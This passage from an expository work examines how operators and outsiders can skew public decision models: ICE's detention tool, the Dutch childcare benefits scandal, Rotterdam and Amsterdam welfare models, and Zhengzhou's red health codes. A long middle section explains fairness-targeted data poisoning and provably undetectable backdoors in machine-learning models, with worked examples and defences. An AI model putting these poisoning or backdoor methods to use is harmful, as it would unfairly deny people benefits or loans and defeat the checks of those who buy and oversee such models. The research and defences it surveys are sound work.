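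ICE confirmed the change when reporters asked about it in 2018. A spokesman quoted by the ABA Journal said that "Final custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers." This is true, and the New York figures show how much power supervisors had, but it is a weak defence of the tool because officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. The spokesman added that the tool could still make recommendations about bond. In New York, it had not recommended bond in any of 11,185 decisions since February 13, 2015.

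A better defence is that the change was a policy decision. Voters had elected a president who promised tougher enforcement, and his administration had openly dropped the old priorities and announced that it would no longer exempt any class of deportable people. ICE may change its own software to carry out a new policy. Hausman also describes the change as a policy decision, but suggests that such decisions should be made openly.

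The strength of this defence depends on the tests of authority, disclosure and stated purpose. The authority test is the hardest to decide. Nobody disputes that ICE could edit its own program, but federal rules require an officer to consider whether each person is dangerous or likely to miss a hearing, and permission to edit the program does not remove that requirement. The preliminary injunction suggests the judge thought the New York office probably had skipped this step, although a temporary order does not settle the question.

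ICE fails the disclosure test. The public learned from a Reuters report in June 2018, a year after the change, that the tool had stopped recommending release. ICE does not share the tool's assessment of a detainee with the detainee, their lawyer, or the immigration judge who reviews ICE's decision, so a lawyer who does not know about a high flight risk rating cannot challenge it.

Even the older versions became public only after a lawsuit. In 2014 Evans, Koulish and three colleagues requested the scoring rules under the Freedom of Information Act. ICE's parent agency, the Department of Homeland Security, replied that it had no such records, although it had described the tool to Congress. They sued in February 2016 and signed a settlement on January 19, 2017, the day before Trump took office, but then had to press the department to hand over what it had agreed to. It eventually released more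 than 1,700 pages, along with summary results for 1.4 million assessments. People would have little chance to game this formula if it were published, so the argument Colombia used to justify secrecy is weak here. An arrested person cannot change the date of a conviction, and much of the public safety score comes straight from government databases.

The result of the purpose test depends on which statement of purpose is used. ICE presented the tool to the public as a measure of danger and flight risk, and a tool that can never recommend release for low-risk people no longer serves that purpose. But ICE told staff in a 2012 internal guide that the tool would support the agency's enforcement priorities, and both the 2015 and 2017 versions served that purpose. The public statement seems the better one to use because it was the justification for detaining people.

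On this reading, the 2017 change was manipulation as well as policy, since it fails the tests of disclosure and purpose. The 2015 version also fails both. Obama had announced the priorities behind it, but not that ICE would score them as flight risk. The summary screen showed supervisors only the resulting level, and they did not have to open the details. A supervisor could approve detention for someone rated "high flight risk" without learning that the rating was based on the person having crossed the border after January 1, 2014.

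## Choosing the facts that count in welfare fraud models, 2013 to 2025

ICE set the points in its detention tool by hand. The operator of a learned model influences the results less directly, by choosing the features and past cases it learns from. In three Dutch cities and agencies that used learned models, those choices helped determine whom officials investigated. The models selected people for staff to check but did not decide anyone's benefits.

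### Nationality in the childcare benefits model

The Dutch government pays part of the childcare costs of about 583,000 households. It pays in advance, based on what parents report, and claims back any excess. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax administration's benefits department used a model to look for mistakes in childcare and rent benefit applications before each monthly payment.

*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes in detail how the model worked. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The training produced a scorecard, a table of points like the one Colombia used for its poverty scores, except that a computer calculated the points. The total became a risk score between 0 and 1.

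Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, lists income, debts to the department, the number of children and the distance from home to the childcare among the features of the childcare benefit model. The average score was only 0.05. Staff checked by hand as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for, without seeing the scores or the reasons for them.

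Another feature was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. People with dual nationality counted as Dutch if either nationality was Dutch. In the May 2018 scorecard, one value of this feature added 8 points and the other subtracted 1. The scorecard labels the values only as 1 and 0, but the head of the department told the authority that not being Dutch raised the risk. So a parent without Dutch nationality presumably scored 9 points more than a Dutch parent with an otherwise identical file. Nationality alone could not put anyone at the top of the list, but 9 points could move someone there who was already close.

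The ministry gave two reasons for including the feature. A criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. Staff had also noticed more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality, who sometimes struggled with the process. In 2013 the deputy national ombudsman questioned the feature. After hearing the department's explanation, he concluded that the selection rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect.

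The feature probably predicted mistakes at first, since the department says it never used features that didn't. The authority still found it unlawful and discriminatory. Foreigners can claim childcare benefit if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, and asking only whether someone is Dutch does not establish that. The authority suggested a feature that also covered EU citizens registered with a Dutch municipality and other foreigners with a valid residence permit. This would have been closer to what the law requires and would have treated a lawful resident from Ghana the same as a Dutch citizen.

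A learned model can flag the same group more and more, because checking that group more often turns up more of the group's mistakes. The Dutch model learned partly from applications it had selected. But the ministry says the weight on nationality shrank over time, as staff added more examples of correct applications from foreigners. In October 2018 the department removed nationality from the childcare model because it no longer improved the predictions. Almost two years later, the authority found that using it had been discriminatory.

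Removing it left another feature that could indicate nationality, which measured how long ago the applicant had received a citizen service number, the Dutch personal identification number. According to the department's documentation, its purpose was to find out how long someone had been in the country. A 35-year-old who received a number three years ago has almost certainly moved there from abroad. The ministry drew parliament's attention to this link only in April 2022, in another letter (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2022).

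### Separating the model from the enforcement policy

When the model selected a new application, the parent had to wait for payment, sometimes for months. If the parent was already receiving the benefit, they kept getting the old amount but had to wait for any increase. Staff often asked for documents, and could wrongly cut the benefit if these did not arrive or the department failed to record them properly.

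The worst harm came afterwards, from how strictly the department applied the law. Until the end of 2019, staff could stop the benefit and demand repayment because a document was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of their own share of the costs. Some households had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and many applicants spent years in serious financial trouble. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021.

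The best evidence of how much of this the model caused is a study by the benefits department, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). Over its lifetime the model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit. They came from just over 80,000 people, of whom the government has recognised about 5,500 as victims of the scandal. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases, but this is weak evidence that the model was accurate, because under such a strict policy a missing document could count against a parent as much as a false claim.

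The study compared 1,200 files selected by the model with 1,200 selected in other ways and found no sign that staff had treated the first group more harshly.

| | Selected by the model | Selected in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| Staff telephoned the applicant or a third party | 140 of 1,200 | 83 of 1,200 |
| Department put the applicant on its fraud register within a year | 28 of 1,200 | 34 of 1,200 |
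| Staff marked the applicant for manual checks of all future changes (childcare only) | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| Government later recognised the applicant as a victim (childcare only) | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

The last row leaves out files the researchers picked because they belonged to recognised victims. It suggests that the comparison group, parents the department selected because they received large benefits, fared about as badly as the parents the model selected.

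The study has weaknesses. The department's own staff went through the files, although two outside professors reviewed the design and results. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable because staff had checked many of the people in it shortly before. The study also deliberately did not examine whether the model had selected people fairly.

The model selected some people for checks, and under the enforcement policy a check could ruin a family. The ministry's 2022 analysis found that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those selected. Any model that looks for costly mistakes would produce some of this over-representation, because poorer families receive larger benefits, but the nationality feature added to it.

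The department also used nationality in fraud searches outside the model. In 2014, after a report of possible fraud, staff pulled the records of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for a benefit. The search returned 6,074 applicants for childcare benefit. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed a €2.75 million fine on the finance minister: €1 million for the model's nationality feature, €1 million for using nationality in fraud searches like this one, and €750,000 for keeping records of Dutch citizens' other nationalities. The tax administration's fraud blacklist led to a separate fine in 2022, according to EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022), a summary from the EU's data protection board.

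### Evidence of concealment

In July 2017 the authority asked the tax administration about its use of nationality. The director-general replied that the administration had no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants for childcare benefit and did not use nationality to select them for extra checks. The model included the nationality feature at the time. In May 2018 the benefits system still held second nationalities for 1.4 million people. The head of the benefits department did not admit until April 2019 that the earlier statements had been incorrect or incomplete.

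The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that these statements had misled it and delayed its investigation, and it counted this against the tax administration when setting the fines. It did not rule on whether the director-general knew the statements were wrong. Some of the department's staff knew about the nationality feature, because the department had discussed it with the deputy ombudsman four years earlier. The statements may still have been an honest mistake, since the organisation is large and the model never used second nationalities as such.

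In December 2021 the ministry also wrongly told Parliament that the department's investigations of organised fraud had not used the model. It corrected this four months later. A screening team had added the risk scores to reports of suspected abuse and could pass them on to fraud investigators. A later review by the accountancy firm PwC found that sharing the scores with other agencies had not directly led to anyone losing a benefit.

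Of the three tests for manipulation (authority, disclosure and stated purpose), disclosure provides the strongest case, because the department later gave its regulator false information about how it used nationality. Adding nationality to the model was a bad design choice and illegal, but there is no good evidence that anyone did it to drive foreigners off benefits, which would have violated the model's stated purpose.

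### Changing one feature at a time in Rotterdam

The ministry argued in 2022 that changing a single feature would probably not have stopped the model from selecting most of the people it did, because they scored high on several features. It based this on differences between group averages, which cannot show what would have happened to any one person. A better test is to change one fact in a person's file, keep everything else the same and run the model again.

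*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how reporters at WIRED and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, examined a model that the city of Rotterdam had used since 2017 to look for welfare fraud. The model, built with the consultancy Accenture, ranked the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk. Each year the city investigated, on average, about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some had to supply bank statements, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes to see who lived there.

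Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine tests to facts about a person, such as sex and age, and produces a number. Each new tree is built to correct the errors left by the trees before it. The model had 500 trees and used 315 features, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It had no table of points that anyone could read, and the effect of one fact could depend on all the others.

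To test the effect of gender, the reporters made two copies of the city's training data, marked everyone in one as a man and everyone in the other as a woman, and ran both through the model. They counted a person as flagged if their score was above the cutoff for the top 10% of scores in the original data. By this measure, the model flagged about 9% of the all-male copy and 11.3% of the all-female copy. The reporters ran similar tests on other features and combinations of features.

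| First copy | Second copy | How much more likely the second was to be flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone a man | Everyone a woman | 1.25 times |
| Everyone passed the Dutch language requirement 720 days ago | Nobody has passed it | More than 1.5 times |
| Everyone has strong Dutch | Everyone has poor Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Everyone a single Dutch man | Everyone a migrant mother | More than 5 times |

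Several features change at once in the last two rows, because about 20 of the 315 features concerned language. Age had the largest effect of any single feature. Younger people scored higher, and changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559.

This method can separate a feature's effect from the effects of circumstances that go with it. In the unaltered data, parents' share of the flagged group was almost 1.7 times their overall share. When the reporters changed every record to show one child and left everything else the same, the ratio was only 1.09. Most of the difference came from other characteristics that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship, so deleting the parenthood feature would have helped parents only a little. For gender, other differences between men and women partly cancelled the effect. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's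 in the real data, but nearly 0.02 higher when only gender changed.

Some of the model's predictions rested on very little evidence. The training data contained 52 people under 27, whereas a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. Many of the past cases came from anonymous tips or from campaigns against particular groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of those the city had investigated at random. A biased choice of past investigations can skew a model in a similar way to deliberate data poisoning, even if no one intends it.

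The city evaluated the model itself and found it 50% better than picking people at random. If that refers to the share of investigations that find something wrong, about 32 in 100 would do so instead of 21, and about two-thirds of the people investigated would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing", which seems a bit harsh if the city's figure is right.

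The tests cannot show whether the model was wrong about women more often than about men. The reporters would have needed to know who in the data had committed fraud, and Rotterdam refused to tell them, citing privacy. Some of the altered profiles were also unrealistic, such as a person over 60 with a small child. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) found in simulated audits that removing or anonymising data can make even simple comparisons between groups unreliable. The Rotterdam reporters had the model, so they could at least measure how it responded to each change.

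After public records requests and long negotiations, the city handed over the code and eventually the model, but not the training data. It sent charts summarising the data instead, but the file containing them accidentally included the real records, without names. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

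Rotterdam accepted the main findings and said its own tests had found similar bias. It had changed the selection of features four times before suspending the model in 2021. The city agreed that the language features were an unacceptable stand-in for a migrant background, and said that no such model could be completely free of bias. Its code included a test for whether certain groups were over-represented among those flagged, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

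This looks like bad design and neglect, with little sign that Rotterdam hid anything from outsiders. Of the dozens of cities the reporters contacted, only Rotterdam gave them this much access. It was less open with the people it investigated. Outside auditors found in 2021 that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to an article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

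### Reweighting the past in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, called Smart Check, to reproduce the first screening of welfare applications, in which the city decides which ones to investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports, it used only 15 features, none of which explicitly referred to gender or racial background. It was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate effect for each feature and largely adds these effects together, so staff can see what each feature contributed. A flagged application was not automatically rejected, but investigators could ask for bank statements, call the applicant to a meeting or visit their home.

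Other features can still stand in for gender and ethnicity, so Amsterdam also reweighted the training data, making some old files count more than others. The city later abandoned Smart Check.

The following invented example uses a common method of reweighting. A city has 1,000 old files, of which 280 turned out to be worth investigating. That was true of 160 of the 400 applicants born abroad (40%) and 120 of the 600 born in the country (20%). To remove the link between birthplace and outcome, the city gives every file in a group with a given outcome this value:

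value = (files in the group × files with that outcome) / (all files × files in the group with that outcome)

| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 160 files, each counting as 0.7 | 240 files, each counting as 1.2 |
| Born in the country | 120 files, each counting as 1.4 | 480 files, each counting as 0.9 |

The 160 files now count as 112 and the 120 files as 168, so both groups have a rate of 28%. A model trained on these values gives fewer points to facts common among suspicious applicants born abroad, such as sharing a flat, and more points to facts common among those born in the country, such as irregular earnings.

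Suppose the city has 2,000 new applicants, half born abroad and half born in the country, and enough staff to investigate 200. The original model flags 130 people born abroad and 70 born in the country. In each group, 60% of those flagged have done nothing wrong, which is 78 people born abroad and 42 born in the country. The reweighted model flags 100 from each group. Thirty people born abroad drop off the list, 21 of them innocent, and 30 people born in the country take their places, 24 of them innocent. The reweighted model therefore wrongly flags 57 people born abroad and 66 born in the country.

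The adjustment has spared 21 innocent people and exposed 24 others, and people born in the country are now more likely than people born abroad to face a groundless investigation. As long as the city carries out 200 investigations, each person who drops out of the top 200 is replaced by someone else. A woman with irregular earnings who used to be 210th on the list might now be 190th and be investigated, although nothing in her file has changed.

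That may still be the right choice. If the old files show a rate of 40% for people born abroad only because past investigators were quicker to suspect them, the original model was repeating an injustice and the new values correct for it. If the difference was real, the city has chosen to spread investigations more evenly and catch less fraud. It is impossible to tell which is true from the old files, because they cover only the cases investigators chose to look at. A random sample of investigations, like the one Rotterdam had, would help answer the question.

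Reweighting deliberately changes the training data to raise some people's scores and lower others'. An engineer who wanted to protect one group at another's expense could use the same formula with different values, and a woman with irregular earnings could not tell whether this had happened unless the city published the values.

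## Altered training data and hidden triggers, 2020 to 2026

Amsterdam reweighted its own training data to make a model fairer. Someone who can add records to an operator's training data, but change nothing else, can make a model less fair, though only if the model is learned from data.

Until about 2020, most research on data poisoning dealt with attacks that make a model less accurate. Operators have a good chance of catching those attacks because they usually test accuracy first. A model that treats one group worse but is about as accurate overall could pass the same test.

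### The turn to fairness

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, looked for false records that would widen the gap between two groups without reducing the model's accuracy much. They imagined the developer of a tool for predicting reoffending choosing its training records in a discriminatory way, or a few dishonest respondents corrupting an online survey later used as training data.

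The researchers tested the attack on the records of 6,167 people in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had published the records to examine COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. The researchers trained their own models on them and did not tamper with COMPAS itself. The poisoned models wrongly gave favourable predictions to more people in the favoured group and wrongly denied them to more people in the other group. An ordinary attack aimed at accuracy affected the gap between the groups much less.

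The attack was most reliable when the attacker had full access to the model and its training data. An attacker with only similar data could design the false records against a substitute model, and these often worked on the real one. But once the false records passed about 20%, the results became erratic, and accuracy sometimes fell far enough to reveal the attack. False records designed for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as a scorecard does, had less effect on models built from decision trees.

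Later that year, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, tested two more attacks, using gender as the group. One strengthens the link between gender and the decision across the whole dataset. The other adds false records that resemble a few real ones and have the same gender but the opposite outcome, so that the model misjudges similar people. The researchers point out that an attacker might want to make a government agency's model look unfair to discredit the agency. Such an attack would harm both the agency and the people its model misjudged.

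Mehrabi and colleagues adjusted each false record until it would pass an automatic filter, an obvious defence that removes unusual records before training. They left open whether other defences designed against attacks on accuracy would work better.

### How false records make gender decide

The attacker in Chan and Tong's 2025 paper has a copy of the training data and can add enough records to double its size, but cannot edit or delete existing ones. The attacker also trains a stand-in model to predict how the target model will respond. Chan and Tong did not test a stand-in of a different type from the target.

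They assume that the target uses group membership as a feature, which helps the attacker a great deal. Rotterdam's fraud model used gender, but many operators leave it out. In those models, the false records would have to work through other features correlated with gender.

An example with invented numbers illustrates their theorem about naive Bayes, a simple model that treats each feature as separate evidence. A lender has records of 1,000 old loans, 500 of which were repaid. Women took out 200 of the repaid loans and 300 of the unrepaid ones, so the model multiplies a woman's odds of repayment by 200/300, or 0.67. People with steady jobs took out 350 of the repaid loans and 150 of the unrepaid ones, so the model multiplies their odds by 350/150, or 2.33. The lender approves anyone whose odds are above 1.

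Someone now adds 500 false records of men who repaid and 500 of women who did not, with half of each group listed as having a steady job.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | × 0.67 | × 0.25 |
| Being a man | × 1.5 | × 4 |
| Having a steady job | × 2.33 | × 1.5 |
| Having no steady job | × 0.43 | × 0.67 |
| Woman with a steady job | 1.56, approved | 0.38, refused |
| Man without a steady job | 0.64, refused | 2.67, approved |

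The false records make gender count for more and a job count for less, and the lender now approves every man and refuses every woman. An attacker would need more false records to do this to a model with more features. If the lender used five features as informative as a steady job, a woman with all five in her favour would still have odds of 0.25 × 1.5⁵, or about 1.9, and would get her loan. With 9,000 false records instead of 1,000, her odds would fall to about 0.06. This is why the theorem assumes that the attacker can add an unlimited number. Enough false records will outweigh any amount of real evidence, but the theorem does not specify how many are needed.

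### Results on three datasets

Chan and Tong measured unfairness with the demographic parity gap and the equalized odds difference. The equalized odds difference compares people whose true outcomes were the same. Suppose the lender approves 90% of the men who would repay and 70% of the women who would, a gap of 20 points. Among people who would not repay, it approves 30% of men and 25% of women, a gap of 5 points. The equalized odds difference is the larger gap, 20 points. The lender cannot attribute it to men repaying more often, because each gap compares men and women with the same repayment outcome.

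The experiments tested the attack on records of 800 German borrowers, 1,500 people asked about their drug use, and 5,771 people from the COMPAS data. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the attack widened the demographic parity gap and reduced accuracy when the attacker added one false record for every real one. The nearest neighbours model classifies each person by the most similar people in the training data.

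| Model | German credit | Drug use | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | gap +27, accuracy −41 | gap +78, accuracy −41 | gap +78, accuracy −42 |
| Logistic regression | gap +78, accuracy −24 | gap +79, accuracy −24 | gap +77, accuracy −28 |
| Decision tree | gap +64, accuracy −22 | gap +58, accuracy −21 | gap +78, accuracy −31 |
| Nearest neighbours | gap +15, accuracy −19 | gap +67, accuracy −25 | gap +11, accuracy −4 |

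In four of the twelve cases, the equalized odds difference reached its maximum of 1. These effects are huge but also easy to notice. False records make up half of the training data here, although the paper's abstract describes them as "a small fraction" of it. In all but one case, accuracy fell by at least 19 points.

Some of that loss is unavoidable, because gender is a poor predictor of the outcomes in these datasets. According to the paper's statistics, a model that used only gender would be right about 51% of the time on the COMPAS records, barely better than chance. An operator who tested such a model on clean records would surely notice its low accuracy.

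An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to accept a smaller gap. Using logistic regression on the COMPAS records, Chan and Tong also tried one of Mehrabi and colleagues' attacks, which widened the gap by 61 points and lowered accuracy by 13. Chan and Tong's own attack widened the gap by 16 points more than that attack did and lowered accuracy by 15 points more.

Chan and Tong recommend that operators monitor fairness measures as well as accuracy. This requires data on gender or ethnicity, which an operator may prefer not to collect, and it will reveal gaps only between groups that the operator thinks to compare. The operator also needs records that the attacker could not reach, such as a random sample of cases that staff have checked. Staff then have to run the comparison, which nobody did in Rotterdam.

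### Training a model to be fair

An operator can also build fairness into the training by having the computer find the most accurate weights that keep the gap between groups below some limit. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (Van, Du and colleagues, 2021) showed that this gives little protection against an attacker who knows the model's structure and the fairness rule. The computer measures the gap on training data that includes the false records, so a model can stay within the limit in training and exceed it when used on real people.

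The table gives some of their results on the COMPAS records, for a method meant to keep the equalized odds difference below 5 points.

| | Accuracy | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 95% | 8 points |
| Attack aimed at fairness, with altered features | 90% | 21 points |
| Attack aimed at accuracy, with altered outcomes | 79% | 4 points |

The attack on fairness more than doubled the gap but lowered accuracy by only 5 points, so it would be much harder to notice than Chan and Tong's largest attacks. The attack on accuracy made the model look fairer but caused it to make many more mistakes. An operator who monitored only one of the two measures could miss one of these attacks.

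### Has anyone done this to a real system?

All these researchers attacked models they had trained themselves on public data. Solans and colleagues, Mehrabi and colleagues, and Chan and Tong do not mention any confirmed case of someone poisoning a model that an agency, court or lender was using to make decisions about people. The lack of such a case in their papers is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because papers about new attacks are not meant to collect incidents.

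A real case might also be hard to recognise. Rotterdam's training data contained far too few people under 27. There is no sign that this was deliberate, but the data would look the same if it had been.

People falsify official records on a large scale when they benefit from it, as town halls in Colombia did. Those false answers changed only the scores of the families they described, but if a model had been trained on them, they could have changed everyone's scores.

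Operators can prepare by recording who supplied each training record and when. If a source turns out to be dishonest, they can delete its records and retrain. Tracking sources takes storage and clerical work, requires keeping personal data for longer, and doesn't help if nobody discovers a trusted clerk's forgeries. It is easiest when the records are few and hard to produce. For example, someone would have to forge about 240 inspections to falsify 2% of the French benefit offices' 12,000 training files.

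Tracing records is harder when several hospitals or banks train a model together without showing one another their data. Each member sends changes to the model instead of records, and a dishonest one can send changes that favour a group. *Fairis* (2026) cites one such attack that increased the disparity between groups by as much as 90%. An existing fairness method for joint training failed to contain it. The paper proposes a rule for combining the changes, meant to limit each member's influence.

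### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

This kind of poisoning affects a whole group. A backdoor is a hidden property of a model that lets someone who knows the trigger, usually a small change to the input, alter the model's decision in a chosen case, while everyone else gets the normal result.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could secretly sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells each one how to change the last digits of the amount requested so that the model approves the loan.

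Suppose first that the bank can only submit applications and look at the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can put a backdoor into any model so that the bank has no practical way to find even one application that the backdoor affects. Seeing some doctored applications would not help anyone make new ones. The proof assumes that some calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. This assumption is not very controversial, since much of modern cryptography relies on it.

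Inspecting every weight and all the training data may not help either. For two types of simple neural network, they prove that no test that runs in a reasonable time can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. This proof relies on the more specific assumption that certain well-studied mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve quickly. The supplier can even plant the backdoor while using the agreed training method and data, by tampering only with the random numbers the method uses.

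Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoned data alone can create an undetectable backdoor, because existing statistical tests tend to detect its traces. A clerk who slips false files into the training data probably could not plant one, so the danger comes from whoever trains the model.

The result for fully disclosed models was limited to networks much simpler than most of those in use. Anyone who saw a doctored application next to the original could also work out the trigger and reuse it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that with one of the two types, an outsider who does not know the trigger can fool the model more effectively than the person who planted it.

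Three papers from 2026 extend the result to larger networks:

- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in common types of image classifier. Three detection tools did little better than guessing. The backdoors cost between 1.5 and 8.5 points of accuracy, which a buyer might notice if it had the original model for comparison.
- *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) covers similar networks. In one test, a trigger made a model mistake one type of blood cell for another 96% of the time, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 98%.
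- Bogdanov and colleagues prove that for some deep networks, even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector. The network's first layer has to consist of fixed random weights, and the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. This backdoor also works differently, since it allows a large change to the input that hardly moves the output.

All three tested their backdoors on images, so their experiments do not show how well such a backdoor would work in a model that scores loan applications or benefit claims.

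### Buying a model from someone else

An agency can test a purchased model on thousands of its own past cases and still miss a backdoor, because the trigger is very unlikely to appear in those cases by chance. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a model trained by an untrusted supplier has to accept the risk that it contains a backdoor.

An agency can avoid much of this risk by buying a model small enough to read. With a published table of weights like the French one, anyone can calculate a score by hand and check that the last digits of a number don't affect it. Such a model may be somewhat less accurate than a more complicated one.

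If a complicated model is needed, the surest defence is to have a second company train one from scratch. That means paying for the model twice, and it does not help if the data are poisoned, since both models would be trained on the same false records.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider some less drastic measures. The supplier could give the buyer a mathematical proof that it carried out the agreed training. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and producing it would take considerably more computing than the training itself. This approach only suits a supplier that provides computing power, not one hired for its expertise in deciding how to train the model.

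The buyer could instead train the finished model a little further on its own data to try to disrupt any backdoor. But a supplier can build any neural network so that the standard method of further training does not change it at all. Choudhary and colleagues did not build their networks that way, yet further training weakened their backdoors only in some cases.

The buyer could also make several copies of each application, add different random noise to each copy, and average the model's outputs, so that a small trigger has little effect. A supplier who expects this can use a larger trigger. The buyer can then add more noise, but that makes the model less accurate on honest applications.

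### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which the US tax authority buys a model to choose which tax returns to audit. The supplier has hidden two lists of names in the model, one of people it will always clear and one of people it will usually flag. Someone on the second list could face repeated audits without having done anything unusual, and the authority would have no reason to suspect the model because it is right about nearly everyone else.

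The defence can remove the effect of a hidden trigger without detecting the trigger. The authority asks the model about random other returns, rather than the person's own, and works out from the answers what this person's score should be. The supplier cannot corrupt many of those answers without making the model visibly inaccurate.

In the simplest case, the true score rises or falls in a straight line as the facts change. Suppose the authority makes up two returns that differ from the taxpayer's own in the same way, one by one step and the other by three, and the model scores them 10 and 14. The score rises by 2 points a step, so her own return should score 8, even if the model gives it 50. The authority repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median result, so a few corrupted answers do no harm.

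The proofs that the method works cover only cases where the true relationship between the facts and the outcome has a fairly simple mathematical form, and they also make assumptions about how the facts are distributed. The method also magnifies small errors in the model, and in the basic linear version they grow roughly in proportion to the number of features. It would not undo poisoning that shifts the scores of a whole group, because it relies on most of the model's answers being right.

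For linear relationships, the basic method needs no new training records, whereas fitting a new model takes at least as many records as there are features. For a model with thousands of features, the method could therefore greatly reduce the data needed. A benefit office with a few dozen features and several thousand checked files could probably fit its own scorecard instead of using the supplier's model.

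## Changing the result for chosen people, 2021 to 2026

A backdoor takes skill to build, and someone has to plant it before the operator starts using the model. A person who can already edit files or results doesn't need one. They can change a chosen person's entry without changing the weights, the threshold or the training data.

Someone can change the result for chosen people by tampering with their cases, which takes only their names. Tampering with the model instead requires a feature that picks out the targets, such as the date of entry that ICE added to its detention tool.

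### Red codes for bank customers in Zhengzhou

During the Covid-19 pandemic, an app gave people in China a coloured health code that determined whether they could enter public places and use services. Each province and city had its own version. On paper, the system was a rule-based model in which a red code meant that the holder was infected or was a close contact of someone who was.

In April 2022 four small banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings, first online and then at the counter. Customers began travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest outside the banking regulator. In June many customers' health codes turned red. According to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, the official count was 1,317 people. Of these, 446 were already in the city, where the red code restricted their movements and kept them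 from protesting. The other 871 were outside Henan, and their codes turned red when they scanned a Zhengzhou QR code from home, so they could no longer enter the city.

The city's discipline authorities blamed Feng Xianbin, who ran a department of the epidemic prevention office, and his deputy, Zhang Linlin. The two had decided on the red codes "without authorization" and ordered three other officials to carry out the decision. One headed a Communist Party department for "stability maintenance", and another worked at the city's Big Data Bureau. Feng lost his post and his party title, Zhang was demoted, and the authorities disciplined the other three.

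A rule about infection could not have singled out the customers of four banks, so the officials must have had a list of names. The announcement did not explain how they got it. It also left unclear whether they overwrote the colours directly or entered false information that produced them. One depositor said that the codes of four relatives registered at the same household had also turned red. The officials may have listed whole households, or the system may have treated the relatives as contacts of someone it had wrongly classed as infected.

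The depositors discovered the change themselves. They could see the colour on their own phones, and those who had been nowhere near an infection could check with others who had money in the same banks. The story made national headlines, and the codes of the depositor with four relatives turned green again the same day. The red codes count as manipulation on all three tests, since the officials had no authority to issue them, told nobody the real reason, and used a disease-control system to stop a protest.

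Three weeks after the penalties, nine depositors from different provinces reported new red codes, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). One said that around 400 depositors had planned to arrive in Zhengzhou that day. The Big Data Bureau blamed "technical issues" during a system upgrade the night before, and said it had fixed the errors by 8 a.m.

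Jia Mei, a homemaker in Shandong province, saw a red code at 6 a.m. and called the city's hotline two hours later. Her code turned green within minutes. Other depositors also said their codes changed as soon as they called, which made many of them suspicious, but the timing of Jia's call fits the bureau's explanation equally well. It would be more useful to know whether the upgrade also gave red codes to people with no money in these banks. Sixth Tone mentions no such people, but its reporters were talking to depositors. A genuine fault could have hit depositors in particular if the list from June was still in the system and the upgrade reloaded it. The bureau would then be right about the upgrade, but the city would have failed to remove a list its officials had left there.

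### Donor criteria in Houston

In the United States, hospitals enter patients who need a new liver on a national waiting list run by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN). The non-profit UNOS operates the network and its database. A UNOS representative confirmed in KPRC's *Memorial Hermann has stopped accepting liver and kidney transplants. Here's why* (2024) that only transplant centres can add or remove patients.

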